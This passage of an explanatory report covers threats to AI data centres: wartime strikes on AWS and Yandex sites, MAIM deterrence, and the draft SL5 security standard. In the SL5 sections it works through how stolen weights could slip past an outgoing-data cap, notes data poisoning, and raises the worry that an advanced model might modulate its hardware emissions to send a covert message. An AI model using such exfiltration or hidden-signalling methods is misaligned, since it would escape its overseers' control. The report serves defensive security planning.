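Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of destruction in a given period, and the risks are independent. A company loses 5 per cent of its compute on average whether it has one site or four equal ones. With four sites, the chance of losing everything falls from 5 per cent to 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one site rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If one site were destroyed, inference could continue at the other three, but a training run that merges its updates across all four after every step would stop until engineers restarted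 it. Such a run is therefore nearly four times as likely to be interrupted as one on a single campus.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidental fires. It is a poor one for war, because an enemy who attacks one site will probably attack others too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a military campaign against the company, and a campaign has a 50 per cent chance of destroying any given site. Each site's risk is still 5 per cent, but the pattern of losses is very different:

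| | One site | Four sites, independent risks | Four sites, one campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of compute | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing something | 5% | 19% | 9.4% |
| Chance of losing half or more | 5% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Chance of losing everything | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

The campaign makes a total loss a thousand times more likely than it would be if the risks to each site were independent. It also makes the company more likely to lose at least half its compute than if it had kept everything at one site. Spreading compute across four sites therefore protects the company much better if the same enemy can't easily reach them all.

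### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran retaliated for US and Israeli attacks by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host US bases. Drones directly hit two facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it came down nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, as quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

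AWS customers had trouble with rented computers, file storage, databases and the console they use to manage them. AWS expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity. Several large UAE banks had outages at the same time. The National couldn't establish whether the damage at AWS caused them, though Reuters later cited a person familiar with the situation who said the AWS outages had affected some banking.

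Six months later, AWS was still making repairs. The company divides each cloud region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working when one zone fails. After the March strike damaged the first zone in Bahrain, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. A second zone went down in April and took the whole Bahrain region offline.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to recover the other two. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had moved in time, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left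 customer data beyond recovery* (2026), so the permanent losses fell on those with no copy elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

The zones were meant to protect customers if one part of a region failed, but the same attacker could reach every zone in a region, much as in the campaign example.

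A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, on 23 September. It affected only about one customer in 20, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, because the company had reserved enough computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over most of the work.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

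Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, a large cloud business and one of the country's two leading AI models. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres in four days. President Volodymyr Zelensky described the attacks as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

| Site | Date | What Yandex confirmed | Training supercomputers reported there |
|---|---|---|---|
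| Sasovo, Ryazan region | 8 October | Complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga region | 9 October | Damage, with part of the site offline | None |
| Vladimir region | 11 October | Damage and complete shutdown | Galushkin |

The dates come from Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) and The Kyiv Independent's *Third Yandex data center in Russia shut down following reported drone attack*. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News lists the first two strikes in the opposite order.

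The condition of the supercomputers is much less certain than the shutdowns. T-Invariant, a Russian-language science news outlet, reported that all three may be out of service, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Yandex has not confirmed this. A site can lose power and shut down while its chips remain intact, so knowing which buildings the drones hit isn't enough to tell whether the supercomputers were damaged. Some accounts also overstate the damage to the sites. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says the drones took out all three sites, though Yandex reported only a partial outage at Kaluga.

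The outage left people unable to order taxis in Russia and several neighbouring countries, and took down the website and app of the pizza chain Dodo. Kanchwala (2026), in *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, counts more than 80 disrupted services. Yandex called its remaining cloud resources "unstable" and advised customers to use other recovery plans.

Yandex has five data centres in Russia according to UA.News, and six according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). A person familiar with the company's systems told the Russian business outlet The Bell that losing one data centre is not necessarily critical, but that losing two causes serious problems and losing three can endanger core services.

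Spare capacity probably explains why the harm grows so quickly. Suppose a company has five equal sites and normally uses 75 per cent of their combined capacity. If a strike disables one, the other four can still do all the work by running at 94 per cent, but this leaves little spare capacity to cover another loss. If the company loses two sites, the rest can do only 80 per cent of the work, and if it loses three, only 53 per cent.

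### Later strikes and the risk to leading training sites

On 14 October Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main competitor in AI. The bank said all its services were running normally, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026). The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the building was still under construction, so the bank's statement is weak evidence about the damage. The site is supposed to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027, so an attack could delay future computing without interrupting any current service.

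Strikes in October also affected sites linked to the internet company VK and the Russian tax service. Russia also continued to attack Ukrainian data centres. Most recently, Russian drones struck one in Dnipro on 2 December, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The report relies on Russia's defence ministry, which said Ukraine's army used the site to process intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage is unknown.

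None of these attacks hit one of the world's leading training sites. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga site at 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of the IT power of Colossus 2. Russian AI is also well behind, by up to nine months according to Cyprus Mail, or up to three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university that the Council on Foreign Relations cites.

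Leading training sites share several of the other sites' weaknesses. They are large, they can't move, and their systems depend on each other. A developer could avoid the permanent data loss that some AWS customers suffered by keeping recent checkpoints elsewhere, but it would still lose chips and time. A gigawatt campus also has several buildings, so a few drones that could disable a 63-megawatt site might stop only part of it, unless they hit equipment that all the buildings need.

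Distance makes attacks on the largest American sites harder, and a government that bombed one would risk war with a nuclear power. But an attacker can sometimes launch drones from inside the target country. Stein (2026), an investor, recalls in the opinion article *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in cargo trucks in 2025 and used them against air bases thousands of miles from the border. Planned AI sites in the Gulf are closer to Iran, which has already attacked data centres and has explicitly threatened the Stargate UAE campus. The UAE is reportedly reconsidering the project's design.

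### Power, cooling and cables

An attacker can shut down AI chips by damaging the substation that powers their site. At Vladimir, regional authorities reported damaged substations, and Yandex's cloud service reported power interruptions. A substation's transformers reduce the voltage of electricity from high-voltage lines so the site can use it. If they fail, the site has to rely on its own generators and batteries, and Microsoft's Atlanta site has neither for its AI chips.

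A small group or one person can attack a substation. In 2022, gunmen attacked two in North Carolina and left about 45,000 customers without power for several days. Two years later, the FBI stopped a man in Tennessee who had planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into a substation. Both cases are from Stein's article.

Cooling is another weak point. The generators and ventilation units outside a data centre are easier for a drone to reach than the chips. An attacker might stop the cooling through a computer network instead. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, said that operators often overlook the systems that control cooling, fire suppression and building access. Someone who compromised them could "essentially shut down all those computers", he said.

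Cutting data cables does less lasting damage because the chips survive, and a training run inside one campus could continue. But users would lose access to models running there, and a run spread over several campuses could not merge updates between them. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the region and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

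A single attack can disable several sites if they share utilities. For example, if two campuses draw power from the same substation, destroying that substation can stop both. A site next to its power source needs only short transmission lines, but an attack on the site can then endanger the power source. The Balakovo data centre stands beside a nuclear power plant, so drones aimed at the data centre also fly close to a reactor.

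### Why replacement is slow

Replacing the damaged Yandex equipment could take up to six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, according to Infobae (2026). Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily buy because of sanctions. A supercomputer specialist told T-Invariant that there was also a worldwide backlog for chips and other components.

An American owner replacing lost chips wouldn't face sanctions but might need far more chips. Buyers acquired about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025, when the world's stock roughly tripled. At that rate, replacing the chips at Colossus 2 would take about 40 days of the world's supply, and other companies would be waiting for the same chips.

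Buildings and power equipment may take even longer, since a gigawatt site takes at least a year to build. An owner that rebuilds can reuse the land and perhaps the grid connection, but large transformers are often made to order. AWS is one of the richest cloud companies in the world, and after six months it had no date for reopening its damaged regions. (The danger of further attacks may also have slowed the work.)

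Renting someone else's computers is faster if there are any to spare. In Russia, nearly 90 per cent of cloud capacity was already in use, and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of free data-centre capacity, less than the Kaluga site alone. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks. Some companies looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

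A user needs more outside help when one attack can reach more of its compute. If SpaceXAI had lost both its Memphis sites at the end of 2025, it would have had to rent almost all the compute it needed, probably from competitors.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the vulnerability of large AI sites could help prevent a dangerous race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

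One argument for expecting sabotage is that one state's superintelligence would endanger other states. If the state kept control of a system far more capable than people, it could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and a state that knows this has a reason not to start one.

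Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to destroying the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats such sabotage as relatively easy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the energy supply as a possible target. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states might escalate from cyberattacks and poisoned models to physical destruction, or the threat of such attacks alone might persuade states to show restraint.

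The threat in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state would retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it would have to act while it could still stop its rival from finishing the project.

Concentration in a few visible sites makes a threat of sabotage or physical attack more credible. Suppose each attack on a site has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. The chance of stopping every site is then 80 per cent with one site, 41 per cent with four and less than 1 per cent with 23. An ordinary training run spread over several sites would halt after one successful strike. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the remaining sites continue, so the attacker would have to hit more of them.

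#### Objections and replies

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the proposal depends on being able to monitor AI progress and intervene before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. Satellite images can't show how capable the models inside a site are, and a better algorithm could produce a sudden advance without any new buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose more transparency about what happens inside data centres, which would help if rivals agreed to it and trusted the information.

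Even a well-timed strike might only delay an AI project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the proposal would succeed. The distribution of compute gives his doubt some support. The five largest sites had roughly 13 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2026, so destroying all of them would leave most of it intact. A government could move the project to other sites in its territory and resume from a saved checkpoint. But a delay of several months might be enough for the attacker if it used the time to catch up or negotiate, and the attacker could threaten to strike again.

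Another objection is that the threats might cause the conflict they are supposed to prevent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. It also argues that uncertainty would increase the risk of miscalculation. For example, a state might mistake an ordinary data-centre expansion for a superintelligence project and attack unnecessarily.

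Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that keeping deterrence stable would require care. They suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, which could reduce misunderstandings, and put AI sites far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by arguing that a superpower wouldn't let a rival gain an insurmountable lead, and would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. If they are right, critics who reject deterrence as unstable would also have to show that some other arrangement, such as a verified treaty, was achievable and safer.

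Protecting data centres also weakens deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences because they might undermine nuclear deterrence. Similarly, a country that buried its data centres or spread them out would be harder to threaten. Even if it did so only to protect them from drones, a rival could suspect it of preparing to build superintelligence without interference.

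The war between Russia and Ukraine gives little reason to expect that fear of retaliation will protect data centres. Ukraine struck Yandex after Russia attacked Ukrainian sites, and Russia was attacking Ukrainian data centres again in December. But the conflict is a poor test of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the two countries were already at war and neither was close to building superintelligence.

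## How a hardened site differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary AI data centre is connected to the internet so that its users can reach it. A site built to SL5, the highest of RAND's five Security Levels, would have no connection to any outside network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what else it would need. Such a site is hardened against spies, hackers and intruders working for the most capable states. Protection from bombs is a separate matter.

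The standard is an early draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it, and no law requires anyone to follow it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It has in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer may get more value from using a model for internal research than from selling the model's answers, so a site without internet access could still be very useful.

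The table compares a hardened site with an ordinary commercial one. The ordinary column is based mainly on Guo and Tomlinson and on the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Careful operators already do more than this column describes.

| | Ordinary commercial AI site | Site built to SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | Internet gateway for users, remote administration, data links to other sites | No outside connection; encrypted links to other SL5 facilities only |
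| Unencrypted weights | On any machine that runs the model, and sometimes on researchers' computers | Only in weight enclaves, each inside a single facility |
| Entry | Staff, contractors and, in shared buildings, other tenants | Staff with the highest clearance, at least two at a time; escorts for everyone else |
| Staff vetting | Each employer sets its own checks | Five tiers, with interviews for the top two and new checks every 13 to 18 months |
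| Hardware supply | Parts from around the world, few vendors, fast product cycles | Continuous supplier checks, tests on delivery, security features agreed before the chip design is final |
| Emissions | Rarely controlled | Shielded rooms and racks, filtered power, no wireless devices |
| Monitoring | Logs of requests and answers; little view of traffic between chips | Close monitoring of staff, intrusion sensors, and signed proof of what each chip is running |
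| Software updates | Frequent, often remote, with many outside components | Only tested and signed code inside the enclaves |

### The network and the weight enclaves

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. In the SL5 design, the air gap surrounds a whole network, which can include several data centres and a secure office in San Francisco. Every site in the network has to meet the full SL5 requirements, so a developer can't save money by adding a less secure annex.

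Data travelling between facilities passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. If each device has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a spy can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25 per cent (0.05²). But the link stops if either device breaks. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time, adding the second doubles the expected outage from about 8.8 hours a year to 17.5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups and whether any long-distance link, however many encryption devices it has, can withstand attack by a leading state.

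A weight enclave is an isolated section of this network, and the only one where machines may handle the unencrypted weights of the most sensitive models. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings all need direct access to the weights, so they must happen in an enclave. Most other research happens on the wider SL5 network, where AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need an enclave, and if it sets that threshold too high, it could leave a very valuable model outside.

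### A cap on outgoing data

An enclave still has to send out answers and research results, so the standard requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit should hold even if an attacker has taken over the machines inside without being noticed.

The time needed to copy S bytes over a link of B bits per second is

t = 8S / B

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so transferring it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

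| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes (a trillion-parameter model) | 10 megabytes of code and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 44 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 185 days | 80 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 51 years | 2.2 hours |

Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a limit, but say it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. It would also have to account for ways to steal the weights faster. A thief could round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually harms a model only a little, and cut the time from 185 days to 46. If the thief also controlled four enclaves that held the same weights, each could send a different quarter, which would cut the time to less than 12 days. More copies therefore weaken the limit unless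 the developer sets one limit for all the enclaves together. But a thief who hid the weights in normal traffic could use only part of the bandwidth. With a tenth of it, the theft would take almost four months instead of 12 days.

A limit of 1 megabit per second would be enough for a research team, since it carries about 125,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 tokens, per second. It would be too low for a large public service. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day, at four characters each, produces 4 terabytes a day and needs about 370 megabits per second. At that speed, someone could copy out a 2-terabyte model in 12 hours. The standard acknowledges that the cap protects weights only when they are much larger than the outputs. One way to reduce the outputs is to delete the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

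#### What can still get out

Algorithmic secrets are small enough to pass through almost any useful bandwidth cap. Even at 10 kilobits per second, 10 megabytes of code and notes would leave in a little over two hours. Protecting them therefore requires limiting what each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this separation of knowledge the central principle of their scale, and recommend restricting where anyone can find a complete method.

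The cap also doesn't apply to storage drives that people carry out. The standard requires developers to use encrypted drives for transfers that are too large for the network, so people will regularly carry full sets of weights out of enclaves. The safety of those weights then depends on the encryption, the keys and the people. The cap doesn't prevent distillation either, because distillation uses answers that leave legitimately.

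#### Training across several enclaves

Each enclave has to fit inside one facility and can't connect directly to other enclaves, which makes it very hard to spread one training run over several sites. Even with DiLoCo, the earlier trillion-parameter example needs 16 gigabits per second, which is 16,000 times a cap of 1 megabit per second.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. A courier carrying a 2-terabyte update daily moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second, far faster than the cap allows. But if each training step takes ten seconds, the sites would merge their updates only once every 8,640 steps, and their copies of the model could become very different in between. Unless someone finds a better method, a developer that follows the standard has a strong reason to train each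 model at a single site.

### Rooms, emissions and people

The rooms follow some of the rules in ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with sound insulation and, where possible, no windows. Pipes and cables that pass through the walls must not leave gaps, which is demanding in a building full of liquid-cooled servers. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Running servers can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute rule would probably apply.

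In a government facility, an outside authority decides whether the rooms meet the rules. Under the draft standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager can decide. The draft lists this as an open question, because a company that certifies itself may overlook faults that are expensive to fix.

The builders would shield the rooms and filter the power supply to stop spies from reading signals that leak from the equipment. Racks that handle the most sensitive models would also need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which reduces the power of a signal by a factor of ten billion. This would be a large purchase for a training site, because 200,000 chips fill almost 2,800 racks at 72 chips per rack, the number used at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether every rack in an enclave needs the full 100 decibels. They are also concerned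 that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the emissions from its own hardware to send a message.

#### Fewer people with access

Staff have one of five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest may enter secure rooms without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one from the top level, must also approve operations on the weights.

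Giving fewer people access and requiring two of them to act together could greatly reduce the risk from insiders. In the earlier example of 200 employees with access, the yearly chance that at least one helps a thief was almost 10 per cent. With 20 employees, it falls to 1 per cent. If the thief needs two of the 20, it falls to about 0.005 per cent, as long as their decisions are independent. They may not be, since a spy agency that knows about the two-person rule would try to recruit a pair.

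Hardening makes repairs more difficult, though. If each chip fails about once a year, as in Google's simulation, a site with 100,000 chips has about 274 failures a day. A restart or a spare machine would deal with many of them, but the rest would require two cleared technicians, or an outside specialist with an escort.

All employees would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the company would also interview employees and people who know them. The highest level adds restrictions on what employees may do after they leave. A private employer can't make all the checks a government can, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors staff. Companies also need an equivalent way to screen employees from other countries. The task force thinks the vetting may not be good enough without government involvement.

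### Chips that don't trust their own server

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips and can usually read their memory, so an attacker who takes over the processor can reach the weights. In the SL5 design, the AI chip protects its own memory. Weights arrive encrypted, and the chip blocks the main processor's access before decrypting them. It encrypts its results before restoring that access. Data also stays encrypted as it moves between AI chips.

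The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a record of the software it started with, which another machine can check before sending the chip any data. Chips on sale today only partly meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

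Even approved software can be misused. If one permitted operation selects part of the weights and another copies results to an output, an attacker could run them in sequence to send the weights out piece by piece. A chip could refuse any sequence of operations that the developer hasn't approved, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could combine many operations into larger programs and check that each is safe. The second method doesn't depend on the chip maker, but it makes the software more complex.

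The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of AI hardware vendors reduces buyers' leverage. This makes hardening more difficult, because developers have less power to get the chips changed. The standard recommends using several suppliers where the market allows it and testing a sample of new chips. Random samples are better at finding common faults than rare implants. If an attacker has altered one chip in 1,000, a sample of 60 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including an altered chip.

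### Updates and incoming data

Ordinary AI sites run a lot of outside software and update it often. Guo and Tomlinson mention a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, that used a malicious component called torchtriton.

Inside an SL5 enclave, a machine runs a program only if the developer has tested, approved and signed it, so researchers can't type commands and run them immediately. This would block a lot of malicious code but also delay security fixes. When Nvidia fixed the flaw in its Container Toolkit in 2025, an ordinary operator could install the update at once, whereas an enclave's operator would have to test and sign it first. The enclave would stay vulnerable for longer, though far fewer attackers could reach it.

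Attackers may also get in by poisoning training data, so the standard requires developers to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until automated tools have screened it. People then review the flagged data, or at least a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. They want developers to record which version of a tool screened which data, so that developers can screen the data again when the tools improve.

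Monitoring is difficult at any large training site. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the fast networks between AI chips have no points where security tools can inspect traffic, and that common monitoring methods may not cope with the volume. An SL5 site relies less on real-time detection, because its bandwidth cap and signed-code rules apply whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

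### Why inference is easier to seal

A site that only runs finished models can be much simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design aimed at SL5, with three main parts.

The first is strict partitioning, which divides the system into sections so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others. Data moves between sections through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If questions enter through one diode and answers leave through another, an outside attacker can't hold an ordinary two-way connection with the protected machines. The outgoing diode could still carry stolen weights, so it needs other controls, such as a bandwidth cap.

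RAND's designers would also use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program or circuit meets a written specification, for the most critical components and the rules for passing data between sections. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple systems, so the design leaves out every feature it doesn't need. By contrast, leading AI developers can have up to billions of lines of code, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A proof also covers only what its specification describes, so flaws outside the specification could remain.

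Several differences make training harder to seal:

- **Software.** An inference site can run the same program for months, while researchers change training code constantly.
- **Incoming data.** Training takes in enormous data sets from outside. A user's question is usually short, although it can also contain an attack.
- **Size.** The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, before counting the working memory for users' requests. A leading training run needs a whole campus inside the enclave.
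- **Tampering.** The weights of a finished model stay the same, so an operator can compare them with a trusted fingerprint. During training they change every few seconds, and there is no correct version to compare them with.
- **Checkpoints.** Training regularly saves new copies of the weights, and the finished model usually has to move to other machines.

RAND concludes that secure inference sites are possible now with proven technology. But its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so it has not yet shown that a complete site works. It accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

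Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, likewise proposes small government-backed pilot sites that support inference but not pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If a developer discovers only after training that a model's theft would be dangerous, it could also move the model to one of these sites in an emergency. That would protect the weights from then on, but it couldn't undo a theft that happened during training.

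### What has to come before construction

The chips have the longest lead time. Their security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before the manufacturer sends it to the factory. A buyer can't add a missing feature once the chips are on sale.

The next decisions concern the land and the building. The site needs room for several layers of fences and controlled areas, and the builders have to plan the continuous walls, shielding, filtered power and protected cable routes from the start. They may also have to separate the power, cooling and fire systems of different secure areas, though the standard doesn't specify this. A vetting programme also takes a long time to set up, but it doesn't depend on construction.

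Large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, so a site meant to reach that size by the start of 2029 would have to break ground between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. Some of the campuses that will train leading models at the end of the decade are therefore probably already under construction, and a developer that wants to harden them to SL5 may have to rebuild large parts of them.

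Operators can add many other protections later. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends several that existing sites can start on now. Operators can restrict access to stored checkpoints, isolate the network that administrators use to control the machines, and vet the companies that supply firmware. They can also plan for specific emergencies, such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint. Developers can improve how they screen incoming data over time and change a bandwidth limit as models grow. Operators can probably install the limit itself later too, if the enclave was designed with only a few exits.

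### How secure today's sites are

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading AI model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that developers' current best practices fall short of Security Level 5 (SL5). The institute, which hosts the task force, thinks SL5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research.

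It is harder to say which level each developer has reached. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, has estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. If she is right, they could stop a capable lone hacker but might not stop a crime syndicate. This is one expert's view and may be out of date, since a company can improve a great deal in a year.

Developers' statements don't establish how well they protect their models. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned in 2025 to protect models at SL2 even if they could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no commitment to specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company's actual security may have been better than it promised.

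Anthropic has described a method called confidential inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data. Anthropic presents it as one part of its effort to protect Claude's weights and doesn't use it to claim a particular security level. Irregular, the security company that worked with Anthropic on the method, points out that RAND strongly recommends such technology for SL4 and SL5 when it is available. Using it is a step towards those levels, but a developer also needs the guarded rooms, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers.

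#### Standards and government rules

Documents from 2026 mostly describe what developers should do and contain little evidence of what they have done. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July, states that AI data centres lack established security standards. A law-firm alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

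The draft covers only the computing systems and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. Its recommendations are also fairly general. It advises operators to check every user and device continuously, require human approval for critical actions, and plan security from the beginning. Private companies can choose whether to follow it. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson intend the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

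In the meantime, companies can use general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation examined several of the most common ones, including NIST's catalogue of security controls and ISO/IEC 27001. It found that they work well for ordinary computing but weren't written for AI training. They don't treat weights and checkpoints as special assets, and they are designed for sites where most dangerous traffic crosses the data centre's boundary, whereas most traffic in a training cluster stays inside. The foundation looked only at sites with one owner and one tenant, so the standards could have further gaps at shared sites.

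The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue, a supplement that adapts the existing standard to a special purpose. Companies that already use the catalogue can therefore see what they would have to add. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, so a site could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still not be secure enough for SL5.

The US government had not designated AI data centres as critical infrastructure by June 2026. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that uninterrupted computing is now a national security priority because government and defence systems increasingly depend on AI. Designation could help the government coordinate protection and learn about attacks, but it wouldn't harden any site by itself. IAPS suggests the more specific step of ensuring that a forthcoming federal rule on reporting cyberattacks covers the relevant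 AI data centres.

### The cost in speed and the case for a lower target

SL5 would slow researchers down in many small ways. They would have to wait for others to review and sign their code before using it in an enclave, and they would have to work in windowless rooms without phones or video calls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic secrets to require isolated facilities and intensive vetting, among other restrictions. Some researchers might prefer to work for a competitor.

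Security checks can also leave expensive chips idle. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of rack costs, stopping a one-gigawatt site to investigate an alarm wastes about $8 million a day. An operator may therefore be tempted to keep a training run going when it suspects a break-in.

The building costs are less clear. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the racks and buildings for an ordinary one-gigawatt site cost about $24 billion, so Nevo's figure can't be used to work out how much of the money would go to security. He doubts that companies would build such a site without government support. If a foreign state steals or corrupts a company's model, the company bears only part of the harm, but it bears all of the losses from falling behind its competitors.

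These drawbacks are a reason to aim for SL3 or SL4 first. Developers could reach these levels sooner, and they would stop many of the more common attackers. If no measures can stop a top-priority state operation, as some of RAND's experts believed, a developer that accepts all the restrictions of SL5 may slow its research and still lose the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that useful improvements are possible at every level, at least for secrets. Work on a lower target is also under way. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on both a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft at a workshop in July.

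Supporters of SL5 reply that a developer can prepare for it without applying every restriction now. The Institute for Security and Technology wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Developers would order suitable chips and build suitable rooms early, then introduce the strictest working rules when a model becomes valuable or dangerous enough. Nevo argues that creating this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

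The reply is convincing for the parts that are impossible to add quickly, such as chip features and shielding. It is weaker on timing, because a developer has to recognise the danger several months in advance, and a thief who copies the weights during the changeover keeps them. The developer would also have to find and delete old copies at ordinary sites. The preparations cost money even if the developer never uses them, and competition could discourage it from switching. Developers can aim for SL3 now and still prepare for SL5, but only if they make the long-term decisions about chips and buildings at the same time.

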